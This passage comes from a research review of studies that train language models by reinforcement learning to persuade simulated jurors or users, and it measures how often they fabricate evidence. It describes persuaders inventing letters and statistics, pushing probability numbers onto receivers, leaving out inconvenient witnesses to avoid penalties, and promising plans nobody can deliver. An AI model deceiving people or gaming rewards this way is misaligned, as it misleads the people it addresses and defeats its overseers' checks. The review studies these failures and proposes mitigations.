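Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model knowingly invents evidence, and hallucination when it fails to notice that the evidence isn't on the list. To tell them apart, they asked versions of the persuader from the start, middle and end of training whether facts invented at those stages were true. They gave the model either the case and the evidence alone, or the game up to the moment of the invention, where the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

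Facts invented later in training were easier to recognise as false, perhaps because they were more blatant. But given the same invented facts, later versions of the model accepted more of them as true. All versions made more mistakes during a game than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination, and that the pressure of the role makes it worse.

These results have other possible explanations. A model that calls an invented fact true during a game may still be lying as part of the game, despite the demand for honesty. Every fact in the test was also false, so a model that training had made more inclined to answer "true" would seem to have lost its ability to recognise fabrication. Adding real evidence to the test would show whether the model could still tell it from fabrication.

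### Reducing fabrication

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the persuader which strategies to avoid. They also trained it on 614 clean demonstrations (games with no misaligned strategies), written either by the same model or by GPT-5.4-mini. Finally, they lowered the reward by 0.3 for each misaligned strategy in a game. The table shows how much each approach reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game.

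| Approach | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

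The benefits of guidance and demonstrations faded quickly once the models were rewarded only for changing beliefs, without the penalty. In one game, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid false claims, then invented a letter as proof that the defendant had threatened his victim. The text it quoted from the letter warns the defendant, and the date it gave was two days before the assault, not "one week" before, as it wrote.

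The penalty worked better but made the models less persuasive. With guidance and the penalty, belief shift rose by 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 76% and 132% after the original training against the stubborn receiver. Starting with GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations increased the gains under the penalty to 31.0% and 48.5%. The resulting balance between persuasion and misaligned strategies was comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

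The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. One reason may be that it counts each strategy only once per game, so a persuader that has invented one fact can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each invented fact would fix this. The same model also assigned the penalties and measured the improvement, so the persuaders could have learned to avoid its labels rather than the behaviour. The students' check offers some reassurance, because it included games by models trained with the penalty.

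Wei and colleagues also trained the persuaders to recognise invented evidence, mixing real items with altered ones so that the models couldn't rely on length or style. The models became almost perfect at this but used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before, so being able to recognise a fabrication evidently doesn't stop a model from writing one when fabrication is rewarded. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without significantly improving detection.

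In the case of the stolen clothes, a Qwen3-4B persuader trained with guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and the penalty still got a conviction, with the receiver at 0.82 after two turns. It relied on the defendants' false denials and the discovery of the clothes under a bed, and invented no note or video. But its published arguments leave out a witness who said she had carried the bag into another room herself. None of the 11 misaligned strategies covers leaving out inconvenient evidence, so a persuader can mislead this way without incurring the penalty.

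### Rewarding each turn

A reward based only on the outcome doesn't show which part of a conversation helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, therefore also rewarded changes along the way. Their persuader, based on Qwen3-4B, tries to get a simulated person to agree to a request. After each turn, a temporary copy of the receiver answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the persuader understands its concerns, is persuasive and has made it more open to the proposal. For each question, the score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If Bₜ is the average score after turn t, the reward for that turn is:

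rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) ÷ 2

The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 5.0% before training and 35.8% after training without the turn-by-turn reward. Doubling the weight of that reward lowered acceptance to 30.0%.

The persuaders' messages help explain why more of this reward didn't help. Liu and colleagues labelled 5,108 of them with 13 kinds of move. Explaining who would do what, and when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of acceptance, but it had the least favourable association with the turn-by-turn reward. Open questions about the receiver's concerns had the most favourable association with that reward but no significant association with acceptance. A persuader trained mainly on the three questions therefore learns to make the receiver feel understood without getting it to commit. There was a similar split in the petition experiments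 between changing people's opinions and getting their signatures.

These relationships may also run backwards, since a receiver who is close to agreeing gives the persuader more reason to discuss practical details.

After training, the persuader opened with a question about the receiver's concerns in about 80% of conversations, then moved on to plans and requests for a decision. Liu and colleagues say this structure emerged from training, but the persuader's prompt already included the instruction "Diagnose first". Training may have made the persuader better at following that instruction.

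The turn that received the highest reward in one published conversation proposed a concrete 30-day procedure with "no forms, no committees". The reward doesn't depend on whether the persuader could deliver such a plan, so training could encourage promises that nobody can keep, just as it could encourage invented evidence in the Old Bailey task. Counting broken or impossible promises would show whether this training increases them.

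### Persuading new receivers

If a persuader learns to exploit one receiver, its advantage should shrink with others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, to train the small model Llama 3.2 3B to raise a receiver's support for a claim, on a scale from 1 to 7. It then tested the trained persuaders on two other receivers. The table shows the average change in support after three rounds.

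| Receiver | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The improvement carried over to unfamiliar receivers, though it was small with Qwen. The choice of receiver mattered far more than the training, since the untrained persuader moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained ones moved Llama. The persuader trained by Liu and colleagues also did well with unfamiliar receivers. On 60 scenarios, its acceptance rate was 52% with the receiver used in training, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

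A persuader can succeed with a new receiver without having learned to give better reasons, because several models may accept the same invented statistic. Cheng and You report that training led the persuader to include more information, and that evidence, credibility and impact were the most common strategies among both small and large models. Their "evidence" label covers any concrete facts, so it doesn't separate real findings from invented ones.

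The setup encourages persuaders to make up evidence, because they must argue for a claim without source material and the receiver's prompt says that the persuader uses information objectively. In one published conversation, the receiver asks for "more specific data or statistics", and DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't one of the trained persuaders, replies with a paragraph full of precise figures and a university study. This looks much like the growth in claim density that accompanies persuasion in people, but only a fact-check could show whether the arguments had become more informative.

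### A test with human readers

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested a persuasion-trained language model on 835 Americans. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that rarely refuses requests and trained it on conspiracy websites, which made it willing to write persuasive text. They then trained it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's persuasion experiment. In the third stage, they trained it to prefer arguments that had shifted readers' ratings more than others for the same claim. Participants read texts on ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each one.

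| Text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Model after imitating arguments | 0.178 |
| Model after preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training models to imitate arguments had a significant effect (0.30 standard deviations), but preference training added almost nothing, perhaps because it reused the same arguments and left little new to learn. Imitation helped most with people who began with low agreement. However, training models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect in the 2025 political experiments.

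Much of the benefit of imitation could come from learning to write a focused argument for a given claim, rather than from any persuasive technique. The conspiracy stage taught the model to continue web pages from their titles, so its texts may have been rambling or off topic. A better comparison would be a model given the same amount of extra training on clear but neutral explanations.

Dalmiere and colleagues measured attitudes but didn't analyse the texts, so the experiment can't show whether the successful versions were longer, more confident or less accurate. Anthropic's collection includes arguments written by a model that was allowed to invent facts, and nothing in the published description indicates that these were removed. The model trained on this collection may therefore have learned some fabrication. It is also puzzling that GPT-4's texts, which were tailored to each reader, did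 no better than a single sentence restating the claim.

### Would people reward the same text?

The Old Bailey receivers differ from people in ways that favour fabrication. They are told in their prompt that whatever evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true", so they could not disbelieve the handwritten note without disobeying instructions. A human juror without that instruction would presumably reject a surveillance video in a trial from before the First World War. If people supplied the reward, training might eliminate crude fabrications.

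Training could leave plausible fabrications in place, because people in the expert-persuader study rarely noticed false claims, and a reward based on their opinions can't penalise errors they don't notice. However, permission to make things up didn't make Llama more persuasive in the 2025 political experiments, so fabrication may help less when a persuader has plenty of real facts. The prosecutor, by contrast, has only a short list of evidence and three turns to satisfy a receiver that keeps asking for proof.

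Belief coercion seems less likely to work on people. The receiver has to end each turn with a number, and the trained persuader often supplies one, as in the claim that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". A model may partly copy that number, but a person may resent being told what to think. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that model receivers may not respond as people do. In the study by Cheng and You, 45 people reviewed conversations and judged that the receiver had changed its opinion in a reasonable direction 77% to 85% of the time, depending on the round. But the study didn't measure whether the arguments persuaded the reviewers themselves.

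A simple first test would be to change what the receiver knows. Researchers could repeat the Old Bailey training without the guarantee that the evidence is true, then repeat it with a receiver that can look up each item on the list. If fabrication still rose in the first version but not in the second, the ability to check would matter more than a general warning. Researchers could then show the resulting arguments to people, giving only some of them the evidence list.
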